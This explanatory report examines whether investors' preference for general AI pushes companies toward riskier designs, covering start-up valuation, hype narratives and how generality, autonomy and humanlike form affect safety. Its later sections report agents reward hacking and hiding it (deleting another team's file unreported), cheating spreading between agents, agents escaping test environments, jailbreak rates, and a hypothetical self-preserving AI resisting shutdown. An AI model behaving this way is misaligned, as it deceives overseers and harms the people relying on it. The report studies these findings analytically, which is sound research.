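# How Investors' Preference for General AI Affects Design Choices That Matter for Safety

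## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can build narrow tools or general systems. A narrow tool does one limited task, such as marking suspicious shadows on a chest X-ray, and a person decides what to do with its output. A general system handles many tasks. The best-known AI companies build general systems, and several say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that could do any intellectual work a human can. Much of their money comes from investors, who buy shares and hope to sell them at a higher price.

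Critics argue that investors pay more for AI that is general, acts on its own or seems human, and that this draws companies away from narrow tools, which are easier to test and control. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, makes the most developed argument about the money. The argument is that a vague technology appeals to many kinds of investor at once, and when it disappoints, its promoters can say it was meant for something else. A narrowly defined technology, such as insulin (the paper's example), has a harder time recovering from failure. The paper is a theoretical interpretation of statements by AI executives and does not measure what investors paid.

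The argument about safety mostly comes from other writers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that competition between AI labs, and between countries, favours systems that are more autonomous and so more dangerous. But a lab with no outside shareholders could still race for customers. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) links funding to safety more directly. It recounts how AI funding moved from government agencies, which wanted military vehicles and threat detectors they could trust, to venture capital firms, which want quick and profitable exits. The timing suggests a link, but the technology also changed over the same decades. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says that developers left the old rule-based approach for deep learning because it proved more effective.

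Written out in full, the claim has four links:

1. Investors pay a *generality premium*. This is the extra price they pay for a company because its product is, or promises to be, general, autonomous or humanlike, with present revenue and performance held equal.
2. Companies know that investors pay it.
3. Companies change their designs because of it.
4. Those changes matter for safety.

The claim is true only if all four links are true. If each link had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the claim would have about a 24% chance.

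The evidence also has to rule out a simpler explanation. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), people will build general, autonomous AI because it is useful and saves users effort by solving many kinds of problem. If so, investors could pay a premium, and companies could know it, without the premium changing any design, because the companies would have built the same systems for their customers.

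### Generality, autonomy and humanlike design

Generality is the range of different tasks one system can do. A chatbot that can draft letters, plan meals and explain maths problems has a lot of it. Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out steps without a person approving each one. A robot vacuum cleaner has a fair amount, since it picks its route and returns to its charger on its own. Engineers call a system with a lot of autonomy an agent. Humanlike design means giving a system a humanlike body, voice, personality or apparent feelings. A satnav that apologises for a wrong turn is slightly humanlike.

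People often talk about the three as one quality, but real products combine them in all sorts of ways.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Humanlike design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess engine playing online | Very low: one game | High within the game: it chooses and plays every move | None |
| Translation model | Low: one task, though on any subject | Low: a person supplies each text and uses the result | None |
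| Companion chatbot | Moderate: it talks about anything and does little else | Low: it mostly replies | High: a name, a personality, apparent affection |
| Coding agent | Moderate: many tasks, nearly all in software | High: it writes, runs and corrects code unattended | Low |
| Legged warehouse robot that moves crates | Low | Moderate: it chooses its steps and grip, on a set job | High, if it has a torso and arms |

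Evidence that investors overpay for humanoid robots would therefore not show that they overpay for generality. Investors may themselves confuse human likeness with generality. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) hypothesizes, without testing the idea, that people are more likely to see a system as a "general" intelligence when it is conversational, immediate and confident. If so, a company could get investors to pay a premium for generality just by adding a friendly voice.

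Each of the three properties also needs its own safety evidence. The useful comparison is between two products that do the same job, one of which is narrower, less autonomous or less humanlike than the other. If that product is easier to test or causes fewer accidents, the comparison supports the fourth link. If the two do equally well or differ only in branding, the link fails, no matter how much investors distorted the design.

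### How investors price a start-up

A start-up with little revenue usually raises money by selling part of itself, mainly to venture capital firms, which invest in many young companies. *Venture capital is killing more value than it creates*, an interview with the writer Catherine Bracy, contrasts this with a bank loan. A bank is repaid with interest, while a venture firm owns part of the company and gains when the company does well. Start-ups sell these stakes in rounds. *Which tech companies are funded may be about to change* describes the usual sequence, from pre-seed and seed rounds through early equity rounds to growth rounds, and then a sale to another company or to the public on a stock market.

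A private company has no stock-market price, so founders and investors negotiate one in each funding round, as Holloway's *Pre-Money and Post-Money Valuation* explains. The pre-money valuation is what they agree the company is worth just before the new money arrives. The post-money valuation is that figure plus the investment, as defined in bunch's *Pre-Money/Post-Money Valuation*.

Suppose investors put $20 million into a company at a pre-money valuation of $80 million. The post-money valuation is $100 million, so the investors own 20%. If the founders held 8 million shares worth $10 each, the company would issue 2 million new shares to the investors. The founders would still have 8 million shares, but their ownership would fall from 100% to 80%. The SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, calls this dilution.

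In the example, the investors paid $20 million for a fifth of the company, and the $100 million valuation scales that price up to the whole. The share that investors get also depends on whether the reported valuation is pre-money or post-money. Generalist AI, which wants to build general intelligence for robots, raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*). Its investors got 20% of the company if $2 billion is the post-money figure, or 16.7% (400/2,400) if it is the pre-money figure.

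Investors compare companies of different sizes by their revenue multiple, which is the valuation divided by yearly revenue. A company valued at $100 million with $5 million in yearly revenue has a multiple of 20. SaaStr, a publication for software businesses, puts the multiple at about 1 for the website builder Wix, 6 to 10 for the design-software company Figma, and 17 or 18 for Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Multiples around 50 are found in industries that investors price on "prospects and futures", and SaaStr says that industry is now AI.

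A start-up with no revenue has no multiple, so it relies more on its total addressable market when pitching to investors. This is the yearly revenue it would have if it won every possible customer. Scheduling software for dental practices that costs $2,000 a year has an addressable market of $100 million in a country with 50,000 practices. A company that promises to do any office job can claim a far larger market, which is one reason a premium for general AI might exist.

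Evidence for a generality premium would be investors valuing a general AI company more highly than a narrow one with the same revenue, growth and founder experience. If both companies have $10 million in revenue, and investors value the narrow one at $100 million and the general one at $300 million, the extra $200 million is the premium. If the gap between general and narrow companies disappears once growth and founders match, investors were paying for growth or for famous researchers. Matching founders is important because, in the survey *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, investors said the management team mattered more than the product or technology when they chose what to fund.

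Some popular statistics are not evidence for or against the premium. Tech Policy Press calls AGI a successful investment pitch and points out that AI companies accounted for 46.4% of the value of all venture deals in 2024. That figure covers AI companies of every kind, including those that make narrow products such as X-ray tools.

### Narratives, forecasts and lies

General-AI companies mostly tell investors about things that have not happened yet. Forecasts, lies and narratives are easy to confuse here. A forecast names an outcome and a date, so people can check it later. For example, *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* reports that in June 2025, users of the prediction site Metaculus expected someone to announce the first general AI system in 2033. A lie is a statement the speaker knows to be false, such as "our software drives this robot" when a hidden operator is driving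 it. A narrative is a shared story about the future that guides investment. Listeners cannot check it when they hear it, and the person telling it may believe all of it.

The sociologist Jens Beckert calls the beliefs such stories create "fictional expectations" (*Imagined Futures*, 2016), though he does not mean that they are false. *The Firm as an Engine of Imagination* (Beckert, 2021) argues that nobody can calculate the future of a really new business, yet investors have to decide anyway. They settle on a credible story, part known fact and part assumption, and act "as if" it were true. Their investment can help make the story true, because it gives the company money to hire people and build the product.

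Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, likewise says that narratives contain "varying degrees of truth". He also admits that it is hard to prove that stories cause economic events, because events cause stories too. The same problem applies to AI, where real progress would increase both talk of AGI and investment, even if the talk had no effect on the investment.

AGI is a narrative in this sense because people who use the word do not share a test for it. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "I think we've achieved AGI". Fortune (2026) reports that the interviewer had proposed an unusual test, which was whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Two months earlier Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that had invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had announced "AGI is here, now". *The Case Against Declaring Artificial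 General Intelligence* (2026) quotes and disputes that claim. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. An investor who hears "AGI" in a pitch could have any of these in mind.

The second link is whether companies use such stories knowing their financial value. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Why Tech Hype Is Rising*, says they do, and that venture capital encourages founders to exaggerate because inflated expectations raise valuations. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in 2023 that venture capital's business model requires hype (quoted in Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI*, 2025). These are critics' judgements, and better evidence would be internal emails or a company that promised AGI to investors and something modest to customers.

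A small piece of evidence comes from a venture firm. A writer at Founders Fund reported in Pirate Wires (2024) that in dozens of pitches a month, someone would say "artificial intelligence" within five minutes, whatever the product was. Founders had apparently learned that investors wanted to hear the term. But founders can use it for a narrow tool as easily as for a general one, so this doesn't show that investors preferred general AI. If a company described its product in the same general terms before it looked for money, that would count against the second link.

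### Pressure and selection

A company can know what investors like, say it to them, and then build what it was going to build anyway. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant 2024), a report on OpenAI's search for revenue, has a chapter called "Marketing AGI, Shipping Commercial AI". If that title describes the industry correctly, companies raise money by talking about AGI while their engineers build fairly ordinary software, and the third link is doubtful. Beckert cites research that also supports this doubt, finding that companies rarely consult their business plans again once they have the funding.

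If general systems do spread after investors start to favour them, this could happen through pressure or selection. With pressure, investors change what a company does. For example, the founders of the X-ray tool add an all-purpose medical assistant because they cannot close the next funding round without it. With selection, investors fund companies that already wanted to build general systems, while the X-ray company keeps its design and runs out of money. The industry then fills up with general systems even though no founder has changed plans.

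Selection alone, without pressure on companies to change their plans, can greatly increase the share of funded companies that build general systems. According to Lyonnet and Stern (2025), the average venture firm considers 200 companies and invests in four. If 20 of the 200 want to build general systems, a firm with no preference would fund 0.4 of them on average. A firm ten times as likely to pick a general company as a narrow one would fund about two, so about half of its investments would be in general companies, even though they made up only a tenth of the companies it considered.

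Research on venture capital finds signs that investors both choose promising companies and influence them after investing. The investors in *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* rated choosing deals as a more important source of value than the help they gave companies afterwards. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, which follows more than 8,000 potential deals at one firm, finds that the companies the firm funded did better than those it scored and turned down, although only 32% of the funded companies had raised more than $10 million. Baum and Silverman (2004), in *Picking winners or building them?*, studied biotechnology start-ups and concluded that investors both spot promising companies and coach them.

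The strongest reason to expect pressure from investors is the return that venture firms need. Belsunces Gonçalves says the venture model depends on the chance that one investment will grow tenfold or more. For the investors who bought 20% of a $100 million company, that means a company worth at least $1 billion, and more if later rounds dilute their share. Bracy argues that these incentives require extreme growth. But a company could also grow by selling a narrow tool to more customers, so pressure to grow isn't necessarily pressure to build general AI.

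Dates help distinguish investor pressure from selection. OpenAI wrote about human-level AI in its December 2015 launch announcement, when it was a non-profit with no shareholders. This favours selection as the explanation for its general ambitions, though investors may still have pressured it later over particular products.

Chance differences in how investors treat start-ups can also provide evidence. *The Value-Add of Venture Capital Due-diligence* (González-Uribe, Klingler-Vidra and colleagues, 2022) studied nearly 2,000 start-ups that applied to a British seed fund. The fund assigned reviewers almost at random, and some scored more generously than others, so two similar start-ups could be treated differently by luck. Later differences between them are more likely to come from that treatment than from the founders' original plans. The study examined the effects of an investor's scrutiny,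 not AI, but a researcher could apply the same design to start-ups with narrow AI tools. The test would be whether applicants who drew a generous reviewer, and so got further with the fund, later made their products more general.

The answer affects which remedies would work. Where investors pressure companies to build general systems, protecting a company from its investors should let it keep a narrower design. Where investors select founders who already want to build general systems, that protection would change little. In that case, the people with other plans never got funded, and they need a different source of money.

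## How do generality, autonomy and humanlike form affect safety?

The fourth link in the claim, from design to safety, is worth checking first because the other three matter for safety only if it holds. Generality, autonomy and humanlike design each create risk in a different way, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these risks than for others.

### Generality

A narrow tool is easier to test because its developer knows what people will use it for. Suppose a hospital picks 3,000 chest X-rays at random from its own records, and an X-ray tool reads all of them correctly. By a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of error-free tests), the hospital can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.1%. This only holds for X-rays like those in the test, but the hospital will rarely use the tool on any others unless its scanners or patients change. A chatbot that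 does 200 kinds of task would need 600,000 tests for the same confidence about each one, and its users would soon give it other kinds of task that hadn't been tested.

The developer of a general system also has to test for uses it never meant to sell. A company that offers its model as a writing assistant still has to stop it from helping someone make a chemical weapon, whereas nobody needs to test an X-ray tool for this. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how well 54 models resist requests for such help. The testers word the requests to get around the models' refusals. A single attempt had a 1.4% chance of working on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

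A narrow tool can still be dangerous if its one task is dangerous. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported changing a drug-design program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Software for designing proteins or viruses raises the same worry. Their narrowness makes such tools easier to test but does little to limit the harm if the wrong person uses them.

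Broad knowledge can also make a system safer. Someone who asks a program to free up disk space does not want it to delete the payroll records. A program that only maximises free space cannot take this into account, but a model trained on a wide range of text can probably predict it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggested training models on news, law, fiction and advice columns to predict what people would approve of, and using those predictions to guide other AI systems.

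Drexler also distinguished what a system knows from what it does. A translation service gets better if it knows some history and chemistry, but it still only translates. Because the risk comes mainly from the range of tasks, a developer could build a tool with general knowledge and a narrow job and keep much of the testing advantage of a narrow system.

### Autonomy

Autonomy removes points at which a person could notice a mistake and stop it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides AI systems into five levels by how much of the program's behaviour the model controls. The right-hand column below applies these levels to refunds at an online shop.

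| Level | What the model decides | Refund example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Drafts a reply for a clerk to read |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths to follow | Sends an email to the refunds or complaints queue |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what details | Issues a refund of £40 |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and when to stop | Finds the order, checks the return, pays the refund and emails the customer |
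| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes and runs a program that changes how the shop pays refunds |

At the first level, a clerk would catch an unreasonable refund, but at the fourth, the money may be gone before anyone looks. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and nobody corrects it, it has only a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. If a person checks every step and catches nine errors in ten, the chance of finishing with no uncorrected mistakes rises to 90%. The true gap could be smaller, because real agents can sometimes correct themselves and a person who has to approve 100 steps may stop reading them.

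Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop before the fifth level. At the first four levels, developers control what code the system can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may find a way around such a block that they did not foresee. The paper's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the alarm ended only when people compared different warning systems.

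Mitchell and colleagues drew their evidence from product descriptions, news reports and earlier research, and sorted it under 14 values such as privacy, accuracy and safety. They then judged how rising autonomy would affect each value. They explain how autonomy could cause harm but do not measure how often it does. They also found that some benefits grow with autonomy, including efficiency and help for disabled users, so their conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" looks too strong.

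There is now more direct evidence that autonomous systems can cross boundaries their developers set. Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that AI agents reached real outside systems during safety tests that year.

The level of autonomy also depends on how a customer sets up the system. A shop could make its refund agent ask a clerk before every payment, or only before payments above £200. A company can therefore sell a product capable of acting alone without making every customer use it that way. Investor pressure would matter most if it led companies to remove these approval steps or switch them off by default.

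### Humanlike design

The usual worry about humanlike design is that people will trust or depend on the system too much. Someone who gets tax advice from a warm, confident voice may not check it. Mitchell and colleagues list overreliance, addiction and emotional entanglement among the risks, and say that these can arise even at the lowest level of autonomy. A chatbot that only talks can still lead someone to make a bad decision. A humanlike body adds physical hazards. For example, a robot that walks on legs can fall over.

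Mitchell and colleagues note that users are more likely to trust a wrong answer from a system that is usually right. People could therefore overtrust a very accurate tool with no personality, so evidence that they overtrust chatbots doesn't show that humanlike design is the cause.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, so the groups differed mainly in how humanlike the chatbot was. At first the voice groups seemed less lonely and less emotionally dependent than the text group, the opposite of what we would expect if more humanlike systems make people more dependent. But these advantages shrank among heavy users.

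People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent, whichever version they had. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The text version was already a friendly conversational partner, so the trial provides evidence about adding a voice, and much weaker evidence about the difference between a chatbot with a personality and a plain search box. It also did not test whether people believed more wrong answers.

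Drexler warns that AI systems may "please the people they harm", a problem that customer satisfaction would not reveal. A lonely user may give a companion app five stars while seeing less of their friends. An investor who looks at how often people open the app would consider it successful.

Humanlike design could also affect how an AI system behaves. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn that well-meaning people might give an AI the goal of preserving itself to make it a more humanlike companion. If that system were also a capable agent, it would have a reason to resist being switched off. This is a possible future danger, and a chatbot's friendly voice doesn't show that it has such a goal.

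### The case for building tools instead

Drexler, Bengio and others argue that society could get most of the benefits of advanced AI without building general, autonomous systems. Drexler describes a large collection of services, each with a limited job, such as translating, designing an engine part or checking that design. Together they could do as wide a range of work as a single general agent. Developers could test each service before release, and the results would still apply to what customers used, because a finished service need not keep changing itself.

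If this works, a company could offer investors and customers a general product while keeping its parts narrow, and a generality premium would do less damage to safety. But since 2019 the industry has mostly moved toward single language models that can translate, write code and answer medical questions. A company can give such a model one job through instructions and further training, but the model keeps its other abilities, and some users will try to reach them.

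The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues against building systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. He would still allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties. A highly intelligent protein-folding program would be acceptable, and so would a simple household robot. The drug-design program is a problem for this argument because it proposed nerve agents without needing generality or much autonomy. Aguirre's case is stronger for the risk of losing control of an AI than for the risk of someone misusing it.

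Bengio and colleagues focus on autonomy. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would come up with theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. If asked whether a new drug would damage the liver, the system would estimate the chance and give its reasons, but it would not run a trial or try to get the drug approved.

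Even a forecaster can influence events. For example, a prediction about an election may change how people vote. The proposal deals with this by having the system forecast events in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect. The system would then have no incentive to choose self-fulfilling forecasts.

A Scientist AI could also supervise agents. If an agent tried to delete a folder, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the deletion causes harm, and would block it if the estimate was above a limit set by people, such as 1%. Bengio and colleagues expect these estimates to improve with more computing power, because the training has a single best solution and extra computing brings the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that today's systems can become more deceptive when trained with more computing power. The Scientist AI is a research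 plan, so it is unknown how well it would compete with ordinary agents.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen made the best-known argument against relying on tool AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He expected agents to outcompete them for two reasons. First, people are slow and expensive, so a company that makes its AI wait for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. Second, an AI that can choose its own actions, including what to look up and what to try next, should learn more and give better answers.

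Autonomy can reduce ordinary mistakes while making it harder for a person to stop a serious one. In programming, for example, a tool writes code, and a person runs it, finds the error and asks for another attempt. An agent runs the code itself, reads the error message and fixes the problem. This is faster, and the finished program may have fewer bugs, but a person no longer runs the code between attempts.

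A tool is also easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could ask a Scientist AI how to achieve a goal, carry out its advice, report what happened and ask again. If a program does these steps instead of a person, the result is an agent. Mitchell and colleagues' sample code for a multi-step agent is a two-line loop. As Bengio and colleagues accept, keeping a very capable tool from becoming an agent would therefore take security measures and laws as well as good design. Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warned that several services working together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

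Drexler did not think competition would force people to hand every decision to AI. Fast reactions are valuable in financial markets and on battlefields, so people will let AI make quick decisions there. Decisions to merge two companies or start a war are slower and have higher stakes, and leaders can read an AI's advice before they act. Branwen's argument applies most where human approval takes a long time compared with the rest of the job. Checking each line of a program may double the time the work takes, but checking a merger plan that took six months to prepare adds almost none.

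### How much depends on training?

Gray Swan's tracker tests whether general models working as agents on the same tasks are about equally safe, as they should be if only generality and autonomy mattered. One part measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task instead of doing it properly. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Broad knowledge of how offices work did not prevent the kind of mistake that a narrow disk-cleaning program might make.

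Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also differed widely between models from the same company. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Small differences mean little, since Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but a gap of 60 percentage points is far too big to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

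All 20 models can do a wide range of tasks, and all of them worked as agents in the test, so generality and autonomy can't explain most of the spread. Training is the most likely explanation. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly concluded that training methods substantially shape how models behave when they have a chance to cheat. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking exercises in which models had to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. Every model tried to cheat some of the time, but more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often. The differences between models were smaller than in Gray Swan's test. For example, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

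Neither organisation trained the same model in two different ways, so the evidence about the effect of training is indirect. The tests also left out narrow tools. A program that can only list large files for a person to delete could not have destroyed the other team's file, however badly its developer had trained it. The results therefore show that a general agent from a careful developer can be far safer than another general agent, but not that general agents are as safe as narrow tools.

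A company that builds a general agent because investors want one might still make it fairly safe if it has the time and money to train and test the agent well. Investors who push the company to release the agent three months early could do more harm than those who asked for a general product.

Even the best rate may be too high for some uses. If the 0.8% rate applied, a business that gave an agent 10,000 tasks a day would see 80 cases of cheating a day. The real number would probably be lower, because many everyday tasks offer no tempting shortcut. Eighty mistakes would be a nuisance if the agent were tagging photos but could be disastrous if it were deleting medical records.

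How often a model cheats can also change when it works with other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, could see their teammates' submissions. Agents rarely cheated alone, but when they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, they cheated 94% of the time. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new task with no submissions to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

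In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate for a model tested alone may therefore be a poor guide to how hundreds of copies behave when a company runs them together and nobody reads their messages to each other.

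## Why would investors pay more for a general system?

Venture firms make most of their profits from a few very large successes. They can therefore have good reason to pay more for a company building a general system than for one building a narrow tool, even though the first may be more likely to fail.

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, studied American start-ups that raised their first venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. Only 6% paid back more than five times the investment, but they produced about half of the money investors got back. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*, found a similar pattern in data on hundreds of venture funds. The best funds lost money on more of their investments than the good funds. They made up for it with big successes that returned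 almost 70 times the investment on average, compared with about 20 times at the good funds.

Suppose a venture firm is choosing between two start-ups. One makes a narrow tool and has a 40% chance of becoming worth $2 billion. The other is building a general system and has a 3% chance of becoming worth $100 billion. Either company would be worth nothing if it failed. The expected value of each company is its chance of success multiplied by what it would then be worth, which comes to $0.8 billion for the narrow company and $3 billion for the general one. On these numbers, investors should value the general company almost four times as highly, even though it has a 97% chance of failing.

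A bank would choose the narrow company, because it is repaid the same amount however much the borrower grows. A venture firm gains from that growth and can spread its money over many companies. If it backed 30 companies like the general one, and their chances of success were independent, there would be a 60% chance that at least one succeeded.

Large funds have another reason to prefer general companies. If a $2 billion fund owns 20% of the narrow company, it gets $400 million if the company succeeds, only a fifth of the money it has to earn back. The same share of the general company would bring in $20 billion. A large fund may therefore want general companies even when they are priced to be no better value than narrow ones.

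Some investors reason this way openly. Radical Ventures backs several neolabs, which are research-first AI start-ups that raise very large sums before they have a product. In *The Rise of the NeoLab*, the firm expects most of them to fall short of the leading AI companies, but thinks one that succeeds "may justify the entire portfolio". In *The Virgin Unicorns*, Etzioni considers twelve AI labs with a combined valuation of about $127 billion and no product on general sale. If eleven end up worthless, the twelfth would have to be worth about $1.3 trillion to give investors the tenfold return they usually aim for.

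### How reliable is the 3%?

The example depends on the 3% chance, which nobody can measure. If the true chance is 0.8%, the two companies are worth the same. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave companies when the firm first invested. These scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with later returns, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, Othman (2020) estimated that investing in every early-stage start-up would beat roughly three-quarters of venture funds.

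Investors who struggle to rank the companies they have chosen probably can't tell a 3% chance from a 0.8% one. A founder who convinces them of the higher figure adds $2.2 billion to what they think the company is worth, without changing the product.

Scott Shane, a professor of entrepreneurship who also runs a venture fund, thinks investors focus too much on rare successes. In CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), he imagines 100 investments of $1 million each, of which 60 return nothing and one returns $50 million. Raising the chance of that one big success by a tenth adds only about 2% to what the fund gets back, while paying 10% less for every stake adds about 11%. But Shane keeps the size of the big success fixed, and the argument for general AI is that the success could be far bigger. His point about price still applies, because the general company in the example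 is a bad investment at any valuation above $3 billion.

### The case that investors are right

A general company might reach $100 billion because it can sell one model in many markets and spread the cost of training across them. For example, a general model might cost $1 billion to train and $10 million to adapt to each kind of work, while a narrow tool for each kind might cost $100 million. The narrow tools would be cheaper for five kinds of work ($500 million against $1.05 billion), but the general model would be cheaper for twenty ($1.2 billion against $2 billion). The lower cost only helps if the general model does each job about as well as the narrow tool.

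A general product also gives its owner the option of entering markets that nobody has thought of yet. Options are valuable because the owner can learn more before spending the money. Kerr and colleagues describe a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so an investor who has to pay the full cost at the start would lose $10 on average.

Now suppose the investor can run a test first. The test has a 10% chance of a good result, and after a good result the project has a 10% chance of success. The investor would then pay $110 for something worth $1,000 on average, a gain of $890. After a bad result, the investor stops. The chance to run the test is therefore worth $89 (10% of $890), so a test that costs less than that makes a bad investment worthwhile.

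A company with a general model can run many tests like this. It can offer the model to a few accountants, see whether they keep using it, and build a full accounting product only if they do. A company that makes an X-ray tool would have to build an accounting tool before it could see whether accountants would keep using it.

General models can also make money quickly once they work. Etzioni notes that OpenAI's revenue went from zero to over $10 billion in the three years after it launched ChatGPT. Leonis Capital, a venture firm that studied 119 neolabs, says a breakthrough can reach paying customers within months, while other research-heavy industries may take a decade (新浪科技, *当估值变成招聘工具*, 2026, in Chinese). It also says general models keep absorbing abilities that used to belong to separate applications, so lasting profits may go to the companies that own the models.

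The option argument is much weaker for a lab with no product. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that venture funding had shifted towards ideas that investors could test quickly and cheaply. When a neolab raises $1 billion in its first round, investors pay before they have learned much. Biotechnology companies also need years of expensive research, but Etzioni says their investors release the money in stages as scientific results come in. Neolab investors usually provide the money in one large round because they trust the founders' track records.

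### The big market delusion

Investors can overpay for the companies trying to win a new market, even when that market is huge. Cornell and Damodaran (2020), in *The Big Market Delusion*, argue that big markets attract founders who are too confident of winning and venture capitalists who are too confident of picking the winner. In their account, this overconfidence leads to overpricing of the whole group of companies, and prices later fall.

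Suppose ten companies compete for a market that will make one of them worth $100 billion and the rest worthless. Each company's investors think it has a 15% chance of winning, so they value it at $15 billion. Together the ten companies are valued at $150 billion, although they can't be worth more than $100 billion between them. If the rivals are equal, each has a 10% chance, and investors need only a little extra faith in their company to believe 15%. The mistake isn't obvious in any one valuation, but it becomes visible when someone adds them up.

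In *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion*, Damodaran (2019) calculated how much revenue each listed online advertising company would need by 2025 to justify its share price in August 2015. The total was $523 billion, but even on optimistic assumptions he expected the whole market to reach only $466 billion. This method can show that share prices and a forecast are inconsistent, but not which is wrong. In this case, it could have been the forecast. Facebook needed about $129 billion in revenue, and its parent company, Meta, passed that in 2023.

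In August 2026 Damodaran tried the same exercise on AI, in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*. He put the combined value of companies selling AI products and services at $5 trillion. If they keep 20% of their revenue as operating profit, they need $5 trillion in yearly revenue to justify that value if the market matures in ten years, or more than $8 trillion if it takes fifteen. He had told Excess Returns in June, in *Full Transcript*, that he could accept an AI market of $5 trillion or $6 trillion, but not the $26 trillion in SpaceX's prospectus. By his figures, investors have priced AI about right if the market matures in ten years and too high if it takes fifteen. The total includes narrow AI companies, so we can't tell from it whether investors overprice general ones.

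The delusion can occur without a general technology. Damodaran's examples include cannabis companies, whose shares lost more than half their value in about a year, starting in October 2018, although the underlying businesses had not changed significantly. Investors could overprice a company that makes only self-driving cars in the same way. General AI is more exposed because its developers promise it will do almost any paid work, which lets many companies claim the same customers.

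Damodaran also says that investors in big markets tend to overlook competition. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* makes a similar complaint about neolabs. It forecasts when each of six neolabs will first have a leading model, with medians ranging from April 2031 to June 2039. FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to have built superintelligence by then, and concludes that neolab investors must expect slower progress.

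### Explanations based on stories

Shiller uses a model from epidemiology to describe how stories spread among investors. People catch a story from those telling it, and the tellers gradually lose interest. The story spreads if each teller persuades more than one other person before losing interest, and dies out if each persuades fewer than one. More people may want to repeat a story about a machine that can do any job than one about X-ray software. Prices for general AI companies could then rise and fall with the story's popularity, even while the technology improved steadily.

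Beckert argues that investors rely on stories when they can't calculate a company's prospects. An analyst can count the hospitals that might buy an X-ray tool, but has no similar list of customers for a machine that can do any job. Stories should therefore have more influence on the price of a company building general AI.

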